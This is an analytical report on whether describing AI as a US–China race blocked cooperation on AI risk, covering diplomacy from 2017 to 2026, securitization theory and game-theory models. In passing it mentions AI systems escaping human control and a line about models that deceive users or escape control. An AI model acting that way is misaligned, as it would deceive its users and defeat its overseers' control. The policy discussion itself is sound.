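# Did the US–China race framing prevent cooperation on AI risk?

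## The dispute and the background it needs

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable AI models. For almost a decade, many American officials, researchers and company heads have described AI development as a race between the two countries. Critics argue that this framing kept the two governments from agreeing on how to handle AI's dangers. Others answer that agreement would have failed anyway because of Beijing's conduct, hostility towards China in Washington that predates the AI race, US limits on chip sales, or the difficulty of checking whether either side was keeping its word.

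The diplomatic record is hard to reconcile with either the view that race framing rules out agreement or the view that it does no harm. By the end of 2024 the two governments had held one formal meeting on AI, in Geneva, and had issued one shared sentence, which affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A newsletter article of May 2026, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, describes what followed as a two-year freeze. Then, in September 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to a standing dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). At the time, the Trump administration's AI policy still opened with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance.

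### The risks that might call for joint action

Four risks recur in the talks and in the writing about them. The US government has put most emphasis on misuse by non-state actors, that is, criminals and terrorists who use AI to break into computer systems or make biological weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side in 2026, described the planned talks in May as an effort to stop powerful models from spreading to such groups. The argument for joint action is that attackers will use whichever model is easiest to get, so strict safeguards in one country achieve little if a comparable model from the other is free to download. In November, however, Bessent complained of "dangerous" Chinese models being used for cyberattacks and said the best defence was the technological lead of American companies, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions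 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

A different worry is loss of human control, in which an AI system pursues ends that its operators did not set and they cannot stop it. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, warned in May 2026 that this could cause trouble in nuclear, biological and financial systems. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen in November that the two countries should make sure AI always stays under human control. The damage from such a system could cross borders. Precautions also take time, and each government has reason to fear that its rival will get ahead while it takes them. If both accept the same precautions, neither loses ground, provided that each believes the other will follow them.

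Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, adds that one country could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. Suppose a faulty American AI agent shut down part of a Chinese power grid. Investigators in Beijing might trace the intrusion to American servers within hours, but only people in the United States could know that nobody had ordered it. However careful Beijing was, it would need someone to tell it this quickly, through a channel it already trusted.

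An armed force that lets machines select and strike targets may act faster than one that waits for a human decision, so neither side wants to be the only one waiting. A promise to keep humans in charge therefore makes most sense when both sides make it. Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communication systems unrealistic, and proposes that the two governments agree to rule out particular uses instead.

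### Race framing and securitization

Race framing means describing AI as a contest between the United States and China that one side must win, and treating the other side's progress as a threat. For example, in January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, addressed a full-page newspaper advertisement to the new president that said "America Must Win the AI War." Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* opens with this advertisement. Saying that American and Chinese companies compete for customers is not race framing, because it doesn't claim that there will be a winner or that losing would be intolerable.

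That claim often rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could gain lasting dominance over all rivals. Anyone who expects AI to give one side such a lead will see second place as defeat and will closely scrutinize any agreement that might slow their own side.

Whether the race framing is accurate is a separate question from what effect it has. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race, and the dangers it named included corner-cutting on safety and a higher risk of conflict. Contributors to a 2026 Cambridge collection go further, arguing that the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can fulfil itself, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Evidence about China's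 real ambitions therefore cannot settle the dispute alone, because the framing may wreck a negotiation, or have no effect on it, whether or not it is accurate.

The critics' charge falls mainly on security-oriented researchers, who work at think tanks, universities, foundations and AI companies and study AI mainly as a matter of national security. Securitization theory, the standard account of how talk about threats changes policy, offers an explanation of how their words could have had such an effect. The international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In securitization, a speaker presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something valued, such as a state, a nation or an economy, and claims that the threat justifies exceptional measures that normal political procedure would not allow. Securitization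 succeeds if the relevant audience accepts the claim. Until then it is only an attempt, which the three call a securitizing move.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" (2024) fits the scheme closely. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the speaker. The threatened object is the free world, and he warns that its "very survival" is at stake if the Chinese Communist Party pursues artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across most tasks). The measures include a trillion-dollar programme to build data centres and power supply. The audience is harder to identify. An essay can have many readers and persuade no official, and an official may adopt the recommended measure for unrelated reasons. Anyone who blames researchers for a policy therefore has to show that the audience accepted their argument, not just that the policy was adopted.

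Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde thought securitization should be avoided where possible because it takes an issue out of ordinary bargaining, which governments need to reach an agreement. But their theory does not require the threat to be China. A scientist who warns that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity is also making a securitizing move, with the human species as the threatened object, and the exceptional measure that follows might well be cooperation with Beijing. The criticism of the race framing therefore does not extend to all alarm about AI. The term is also used in the Chinese debate. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who favours cooperation on high-risk issues, warned in May 2026 that AI security should not become a general excuse for "securitizing civilian AI", cloud services and scientific exchange.

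### What would count as an agreement

People who dispute whether agreement was possible often have different agreements in mind. It helps to distinguish four levels, in rising order of difficulty.

- **Regular talks** commit the two governments to meet and exchange views. The dialogue of September 2026 is the example. The single meeting in Geneva falls short, because no further one followed. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, put the case for this level in the full title of their article: Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking".
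- **A shared statement** commits both to the same words. The example is the sentence on nuclear weapons, which Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in Lima in November 2024.
- **An incident channel** is a direct line through which one government warns the other of a serious AI incident. The governments agreed to set one up in September 2026, though Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose.
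- **Verified limits on AI development** would bind both governments to restrict what their companies and laboratories build, and would give each a means of checking on the other. That checking is called verification. One possible limit is a ceiling on the computing power that goes into training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. No such agreement exists between the United States and China. The nearest precedent is nuclear: under a treaty of 1987 Washington and Moscow scrapped a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch.

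The levels are ordered by how much each requires of a government, and countries need not reach them in that order. Biden and Xi issued their one-sentence statement when no regular talks existed. The top level requires much more than the others, because a government can hold talks, issue declarations and use a hotline without giving up anything it plans to build. Some specialists doubt that verified limits of the nuclear kind suit AI at all. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control fits AGI badly and proposes other models of governance.

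Diplomats call talks between governments Track I. Track II talks are between experts who do not speak for governments and can therefore try out ideas that no official could yet endorse. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a revival of the Track I dialogue on AI, that is, for officials to resume talks.

The export controls in this dispute are US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. The first sweeping set dates from October 2022. American negotiators have tried to keep these controls separate from AI risk. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip controls were not part of the discussion when Bessent proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in New York in September 2026.

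### The strong and the weak version of the argument

The foreclosure argument is the claim that race framing closed off US–China agreement on AI risk. In the strong version, the framing made agreement impossible. Once Washington had accepted that China must lose, no American administration could risk signing anything with Beijing, and Beijing had no reason to trust an American signature. In the weak version, the framing made agreement later, less substantial or less likely.

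Different evidence bears on each version. A single agreement refutes the strong version at that agreement's level, provided the governments reached it while the framing was still in force. A claim that the race framing made agreement impossible therefore needs to specify which agreement. The announcements of September 2026 count heavily against the strong version for regular talks and for an incident channel. They are not evidence against it for verified limits, on which the two governments have agreed nothing.

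No number of agreements can refute the weak version, because its defenders can always reply that the agreements would have come sooner or gone further without the race framing. This makes it easier to believe but much harder to test. It depends on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if some condition had been different. In this case, the claim is about what the same two governments would have done about the same technology without the race framing. A useful form of the weak version would also give some idea of how large the effect was, since a six-month delay in opening a telephone line is a much smaller effect than the loss of a treaty.

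The other explanations for the meagre record of cooperation complicate both versions, and some may be compatible with the argument. If Beijing refused to talk because of chip controls, for example, the race framing was still an indirect cause if it helped bring about those controls. Hostility that predates talk of an AI race is a stronger rival explanation, because the framing cannot have caused it.

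### Chronology, 2017 to December 2026

The White House calls AI "super intelligence" in its texts of late 2026, so that year's dialogue has two names. The chronology uses "AI" throughout. Like both governments, it treats the September announcement as the founding of the dialogue, although China's Commerce Ministry counts a session within that month's trade talks as the first round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

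| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2017 | China's State Council publishes its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aims at world leadership in AI by 2030 |
| March 2021 | The US National Security Commission on AI calls for more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China |
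| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| November 2023 | The United States and China join other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in Britain |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi, meeting at Woodside, California, agree to hold government talks on AI |
| March 2024 | The UN General Assembly adopts a US-drafted resolution on AI, with China as a co-sponsor |
| May 2024 | US and Chinese officials meet in Geneva to discuss AI |
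| July 2024 | The UN General Assembly adopts a Chinese-drafted resolution on AI, with the United States as a co-sponsor |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima, affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| January 2025 | Trump returns to office and revokes Biden's executive order on AI; the Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan |
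| July 2025 | China proposes a world organisation for cooperation on AI |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump visits China; the two presidents agree to set up a government dialogue on AI |
| 20 September 2026 | Bessent proposes an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York |
| 25–26 September 2026 | Both governments announce the AI dialogue, with the next round due in November, and an incident channel |
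| 16 November 2026 | The US Commerce Department further restricts China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen; Bessent reports an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, which does not appear in Xinhua's account |
| Mid-December 2026 | Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami |

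## The argument that race framing closed off agreement

Critics of the race framing seldom state in full the argument that it closed off agreement. The argument has four premises and a conclusion, and each premise needs a different kind of evidence.

1. Security-oriented researchers supplied a narrative in which Chinese AI threatens the United States. Texts in which researchers made this case before officials did, and which officials then cited, would support the premise. It fails if officials or company heads got there first.
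2. American officials accepted the narrative. Speeches are weak evidence, since a politician can repeat a slogan without believing it. A costly decision that officials justified, in private as well as in public, by the need to beat China would be better. Decisions that make no sense for a government in a race count against the premise.
3. Their acceptance raised the political cost of dealing with Beijing and lowered Chinese trust in Washington. An official who dropped a proposal for fear of looking soft would support the claim about cost, and talks that went ahead without a political price would weaken it. On trust, the best evidence would be a Chinese negotiator who gave American rhetoric as the reason for holding back. If Chinese distrust was just as deep before the framing spread, that part of the premise fails.
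4. An agreement was otherwise available. The best support would be a draft that both sides were ready to sign until the idea of a race got in the way. A refusal on unrelated grounds would count against it.
5. Therefore the race framing closed off that agreement.

If company heads did more than researchers to spread the framing, the first premise is false and researchers are less to blame, but the framing could still have closed off agreement. If the fourth premise is false, however, the conclusion fails regardless of what anyone in Washington said or believed. Critics support that premise mainly with signs of Chinese interest in cooperation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on the risks of advanced AI, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that there is much more room for cooperation than commonly thought.

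Interest in cooperation doesn't guarantee an agreement that both governments would sign. Xiao Qian argues that the race framing hides how interconnected AI development is, creates incentives against safety and deepens mistrust. Yet she called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, and recommended narrow steps such as technical exchanges on safety testing and exercises that rehearse AI emergencies. This suggests that any achievable agreement would have been narrow. However, she was writing in May 2026, and a defender of the argument could reply that years of race talk had made anything broader unrealistic.

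Many speeches support the second premise. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records. Transformer cites Axios reporters who found in January 2025 that every background conversation with President Biden's senior staff also came back to China. Officials' actions have been less consistent. The Trump administration repeatedly loosened the export controls, for example by allowing conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take the loosening as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved like a government in a race.

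### What the critics have written

The critics' claims differ and have grown over time. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote their paper in November 2017, four months after China published its plan to lead the world in AI, so their account of the dangers was a forecast. They looked for other ways to describe AI development that might encourage collaboration. They also conceded that the rhetoric "reflects real shifts in strategy", citing China's stated ambitions as an example.

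By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh had gone further. His chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This is compatible with the earlier concession, because a government can want to lead in AI without seeking superintelligence or world domination. He considers what Americans say about China's aims to be fiction, but he does not dismiss the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that AI might plausibly reach a point where the leader could make its advantage permanent.

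Leopold Aschenbrenner calls the opposing position "AGI realism", the view that superintelligence is a matter of national security and America must lead. He expected the United States to build up a lead, spend part of it on safety, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan works only if China neither starts a war to prevent American victory nor resists the terms afterwards, and if the United States still cares about safety once it is ahead. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, finds four separate claims in the case for racing, namely that AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage; that it would be good for the United States to have that advantage; that the United States can get it soon enough to make the effort worthwhile; and that trying remains its best option even after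 rivals react. Someone could accept the first three and reject the last. Advocates of racing usually defend it by saying that China would race whatever America did.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) make the sharpest argument that race framing prevents cooperation. They object that a race needs a finish line and AI development has none. A leader's progress also helps its pursuers. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Arbel and Tokson write that safety standards and agreements on military AI are not even conceivable as long as the only question is who finishes first. They overstated the case, at least for regular talks, because Trump had left China with an agreement to open an AI dialogue four days before their article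 appeared on 19 May 2026.

In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), the technology analyst Paul Triolo writes that the zero-sum view has captured most think tanks, among others, and blames the American approach for upending progress towards a global safety framework. Kerry McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) connects the language of the AI arms race with anti-Chinese racial rhetoric and the idea of a clash of civilizations. If that is right, the language could insult people in Beijing even where the policy behind it left room for a deal. But it would also mean that the framing got some of its force from prejudices older than AI, which makes its own effect harder to isolate.

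### How the prophecy could fulfil itself

Arbel and Tokson call the race framing a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. The cycle starts when American officials, thinking that China is racing for a decisive lead, put money into AI, relax safety rules and deny China chips. Chinese officials can observe these actions but not the intentions behind them, and the actions look to them like a bid for dominance. They expand their own programme as a precaution, and American analysts then cite the expansion as proof that the race was real all along. This can happen even if neither government wanted a race at the start. Scholars of international relations call this kind of spiral a security dilemma, in which measures that one state takes to protect itself look like threats to another.

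In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI before anyone else. Mateusz cites the journalist Garrison Lovely's criticism that the commission's report gave no evidence of a Chinese plan to gain a decisive advantage through AGI. Mateusz warns that if Congress followed the advice, it might provoke the race that the commission believed it was responding to.

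There is little evidence that China has joined the spiral, and much of the contrary evidence comes from the critics themselves. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Transformer reports that China's main programme for spreading AI through the economy never mentions AGI, and that the government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which a serious state-led effort would need. However, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence in 2025, backed by more than $53 billion. The critics say that race talk will make China race, yet by their own account it is still not racing nine years after such talk began. Mateusz's dating could partly explain the delay, since he finds that the version about world domination became prominent only in 2024. But a spiral that began so late can explain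 little about the talks in Geneva in May of that year.

A prediction that the US and China will race can prevent an agreement even if the race never happens. It may be enough that each government expects the other to race. Whether that expectation matters depends on what each government stands to gain and lose.

### Two games with different answers

Suppose each government can either restrain its most advanced AI work or race. The table lists the American result first, and higher numbers are better. The numbers are invented for illustration.

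| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only if neither runs off after a hare. Washington does better to hold back if it is sure that Beijing will hold back (4 rather than 3), and to race if it is sure that Beijing will race (2 rather than 0). Joint restraint and a joint race are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each side expects the other to do.

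The payoffs also determine how much trust restraint requires. Let *p* be Washington's estimate of the probability that Beijing will hold back. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is therefore better when 4*p* > *p* + 2, which means *p* must be above two-thirds. An American government that puts the chance of Chinese restraint at 80 per cent holds back. If analysts persuade it that the chance is only 50 per cent, it races, although nothing in China has changed. Chinese officials who expect this have reason to race as well.

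Now change one number. Let a government that races alone get 5 instead of 3, because it expects a decisive strategic advantage.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives Washington a higher payoff whatever Beijing does, 5 against 4 if Beijing holds back and 2 against 0 if it doesn't. Restraint would now be the better choice only if 4*p* were greater than 3*p* + 2, where *p* is the probability Washington assigns to Beijing holding back. That would require *p* to be greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even if researchers convinced Washington of China's complete good faith, Washington would still race. This holds only for a single round. Governments that deal with each other repeatedly can punish a rival that breaks its word, so expectations still matter somewhat.

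The foreclosure argument therefore holds only if the situation was a stag hunt before the race framing took hold. The framing can change how officials value the outcomes as well as what they expect of China. If officials come to believe that the winner will dominate the world for good, they value racing alone at 5 instead of 3, which turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But if racing alone was worth 5 all along, and both governments could see it, a different framing would not have saved the agreement.

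In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the real situation is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They reason that a race to superintelligence could start a war between great powers, produce an AI that nobody controls, or concentrate so much power that it destroys the winner's own democracy. The worse both sides expect a race to be, the less they need to trust each other to choose restraint. If fear of losing control cuts the value of racing alone in the first table from 3 to 2, and the value of a joint race from 2 to 1, restraint becomes Washington's better choice once it thinks Beijing is more than one-third likely to hold back. Before, the threshold was two-thirds.

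Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assign racing a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and ask when a government would do better to pause work on superintelligence. The answer depends mainly on how bad the government thinks a loss of control would be compared with a rival's victory. When two rivals are almost level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race. A stag hunt appears only once the expected damage from uncontrolled AI passes a threshold, which rises with the winner's prize. They think the room for a moratorium is limited for now but growing as alarm about AI spreads. Their model supports the critics' view that race framing made agreement harder, since talk of a winner who takes everything makes a pause harder to justify, but it gives much less support to the claim that an agreement was readily available.

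All of this concerns limits on what each side builds. Regular talks and an incident channel don't require such limits, so if they failed, the game-theory models don't explain why. The critics would have to look for the explanation in each country's domestic politics.

### The penalty for American officials who engage

Once both US parties describe China as the opponent in a race, each can attack the other for helping China. An official considering proposing talks has to expect that attack, and may drop the idea, reduce it to something harmless or leave it until after the next election. Chinese officials don't see the abandoned proposal, so the US government seems to them to have no interest in talks.

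Senator Bernie Sanders faced such an attack in the spring of 2026, Transformer reports. After he called for international cooperation on AI at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". The head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

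The penalty is therefore real but limited. Sanders held the panel anyway, and within weeks Bessent was describing planned AI talks as one of the main achievements of Trump's visit to China. A politician with a reputation for toughness can probably meet Chinese officials with less political damage than one whom opponents already call naive. The race framing may therefore affect which politicians can make an agreement, and how they have to present it, more than whether anyone can make one. To show that the framing prevented an agreement, critics would need to find proposals that officials abandoned for fear of attack. Memoirs and archives may one day reveal some, but the public record of the Sanders affair contains insults and no abandoned proposals.

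### The position of safety advocates inside China

Some people in Chinese policy circles advocate caution on AI, and they have to persuade colleagues who worry about falling behind. Their case is easier to make if the United States also accepts limits. When the US government declares that it is racing for dominance, opponents can reply that safety rules would slow China down while the United States moves ahead. The advocates then lose the argument or stop making it, so China has less to offer in any negotiation, and American officials can cite its reluctance as proof that engagement is useless.

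The most direct testimony for this argument comes from Shanghai in July 2025. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was there for the World AI Conference when the White House released its AI Action Plan. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails. Sacks described the exchange to Transformer, in an article that draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

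The remark shows that at least one person on the Chinese side saw the connection and thought it worth telling foreigners. It does not show that any Chinese rule became weaker or that Beijing withdrew an offer. The participant is anonymous, the account is second-hand, and someone speaking to an American visitor may have had reasons to blame Washington. Premier Li Qiang still called for global solidarity on AI at the same conference, so the plan did not silence Chinese officials, though his speech came too soon to show any slower effect. Several independent accounts from people who took part in Chinese policy debates would be much stronger evidence, as would a draft rule that officials softened while citing American policy. Such evidence is hard to get because, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out, Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, and scholars have to infer its intentions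 from public messages and successive versions of its rules.

### Whether the narrative created the rivalry or reported it

Someone who accepts all three mechanisms can still object that the researchers reported a rivalry they did not create. China's 2017 plan aimed for leadership in AI, and Taiwan's disputed status already made a war between the two countries conceivable. Officials could read the Chinese plans themselves and might have seen a contest without the researchers' help. In that case, the rivalry produced both the rhetoric and the distrust. The two would rise together even if neither caused the other, and removing the rhetoric would not reduce the distrust.

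Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, who criticize the race framing, accept that competition between the two countries is inevitable for now and that cooperation faces other obstacles. They dispute the narrower claim that the countries are in a race to AGI that one side will win for good. As they read Chinese policy, the leadership wants AI mainly for economic development and has not made AGI a national priority. An analyst could therefore have accurately warned Washington about Chinese competition without suggesting that coming second meant subjugation.

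This is a good answer to the charge that the critics are naive about China. It is weaker evidence that the exaggeration caused harm beyond what the rivalry would have caused anyway. To show that, the critics would need a period in which the rivalry stayed the same, the framing changed, and the prospects of agreement changed with it. The period since January 2025 comes closest. The Trump administration kept the language of dominance, but several of its officials and advisers rejected the idea that AGI was near, and in 2026 the two governments agreed on a dialogue. But chip rules, trade bargaining and the AI models themselves also changed over this period, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the framing.

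## What the official talks of 2023 and 2024 achieved

The United States was already treating AI as a race with China when the two governments first discussed the technology's dangers. It imposed its first broad restrictions on chip exports to China a year before both countries first endorsed an official text on AI safety, so any agreements they reached were made with the race framing already in place.

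### From Bletchley to Woodside

That first text was the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed at a British summit on 1 November 2023. It warned that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, but it created no specific obligations. It was also easy for Beijing and Washington to sign, because Britain was the host and neither had to accept a proposal from the other. Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024) reports that an American official later told reporters both countries took part in negotiating the summit's outcomes.

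Two weeks later Biden and Xi met at Filoli, an estate south of San Francisco. Biden stressed that the two countries were in competition, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), and at the same meeting the two men agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called this a modest result, noting that the Chinese statement was vaguer than the American one and that nobody had specified the form or scope of the talks. Beijing was still willing to publicize the agreement. Xinhua devoted a separate news item to it, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023).

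The Americans had pushed for the talks. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the National Security Council (the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy), recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first gave the idea "the cold shoulder". Chinese officials saw the conversation as taking place amid growing competition over AI, and they were unhappy about export controls. He thinks they came round once they realized that other countries expected the two leading AI powers to act and that China would lose little by talking. Gewirtz is an American interpreting Chinese motives, but he was in a position to know how Beijing responded. His account supports the claim that rivalry made China hold back, but it also shows that China dropped its objection while the rivalry and the export controls continued.

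Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, believed that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, accepted the need for cooperation in principle. He told the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that they were in much less of a hurry than the Americans. After Sullivan met Wang in Bangkok in January 2024, he still expected the talks to be a few months away, the South China Morning Post reported in *China-US talks in Bangkok yield 'useful' discussions on Taiwan, other issues*.

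### Seven hours in Geneva

The talks took place on 14 May 2024 in a Geneva hotel. They lasted seven hours and involved about nine officials from each side, The Japan Times (2024) reported. American officials had tried to lower expectations beforehand. They told Breaking Defense and other outlets that they wanted no joint statement and no cooperation on frontier research, and that their "technology protection policies", which include the chip controls, were not up for negotiation. The Americans wanted each side to explain which technical risks worried it and what it was doing about them at home.

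The table draws on the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) and on the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated in full.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council; Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology | Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
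| Bodies present | White House, State Department, Commerce Department | Foreign Ministry; Ministry of Science and Technology; National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning; Cyberspace Administration; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office |
| Points raised | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI; AI for development; misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | AI that is beneficial, safe and fair; a leading role for the United Nations; a protest against US restrictions on Chinese AI |
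| Verdict | A candid and constructive discussion; lines of communication should stay open | A professional and constructive exchange; both sides still committed to what Biden and Xi had agreed |

Neither government claimed a result. Each used the meeting to complain about the other's conduct, and the only substantive agreement reported in the Chinese account was that AI brings both opportunities and risks.

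### Competing explanations of the meeting

Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment and convenes unofficial talks between experts from the two countries, blames a mismatch between the delegations. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), he writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Four people who attended gave the Los Angeles Times a similar account, saying that the Chinese participants dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. They also recalled that the American delegation had arrived with high hopes, which is hard to reconcile with what officials had told the press.

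Singer's contrast looks too simple given the list of participants. Four of the six Chinese bodies in Geneva deal with science, industry, economic planning or the internet, and one of them, the Cyberspace Administration, is China's main regulator of generative AI. A White House official and a State Department envoy led the American side. The Commerce Department then housed the US AI Safety Institute, which tests models, but it also runs the chip controls. The American complaint may be fair about who did most of the talking, since a ministry can send a generalist and a diplomat led the Chinese team, but it can't be right about the whole delegation.

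In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) repeat the criticism about a mismatch and advise both governments to pair senior officials with specialists next time. They also write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI. That seems unlikely, since neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants and American officials had described the talks as part of civilian work on AI safety.

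Chinese commentators blamed Washington's treatment of AI as a field of strategic competition. In Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), published the day after the talks, Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences said that this attitude lay behind both American suspicion of Chinese AI and the restrictions. Li Haidong of the China Foreign Affairs University accused the United States of weaponizing AI to hold China down. Global Times is a party newspaper and was unlikely to print a Chinese expert who blamed Beijing. But the grievance was topical, because Reuters had reported earlier that month that the Biden administration was considering limiting China's access to the most advanced American AI models as well as chips. Officials in Beijing probably saw American restrictions as the most urgent AI problem between the two countries,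 so raising them in Geneva was relevant to the talks.

Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by a Chinese analyst who has taken part in unofficial exchanges, reports that the two sides mean different things by "AI safety". Chinese participants talk about chip restrictions, registering models with regulators, content rules and copyright, while Americans talk about models that deceive their users or escape control. Many Chinese experts also believe that China already has a fairly complete system of AI regulation while the United States lacks even a basic federal framework, and they ask why Americans should lead the discussion. This fits Singer's broader point that the two governments expected different conversations. If the analyst is right, though, choosing better delegates would have helped only a little.

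Former American officials disagree about whether Chinese indifference to extreme risks was sincere. Sullivan thinks it was. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese companies were concentrating on practical applications and were less convinced than American ones that AGI was coming, so loss of control seemed abstract to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that China was uninterested in AGI or ignorant of its dangers. He points out that leading Chinese developers complain of having too little computing power to compete at the frontier. On Sullivan's account, Beijing did not yet want the agreement that Washington had in mind, while on Remler's it may have played down the risks to improve its bargaining position. Neither explanation depends on the race framing.

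The race framing could still have deepened Chinese distrust. Sullivan says Chinese officials "naturally" regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. He describes this as a general habit and does not attribute it to anything Americans had said about AI.

### Two resolutions and one sentence

The governments found it easier to support each other's texts at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI for sustainable development without a vote, after what one US official described to Breaking Defense as very hard negotiation with China over the wording. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Each government co-sponsored the other's resolution. These resolutions are not binding, and each country got credit for leading on a subject it cared about. Still, the Biden administration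 co-sponsored a Chinese text on AI four months before a presidential election, so it evidently expected little political harm from this sort of cooperation.

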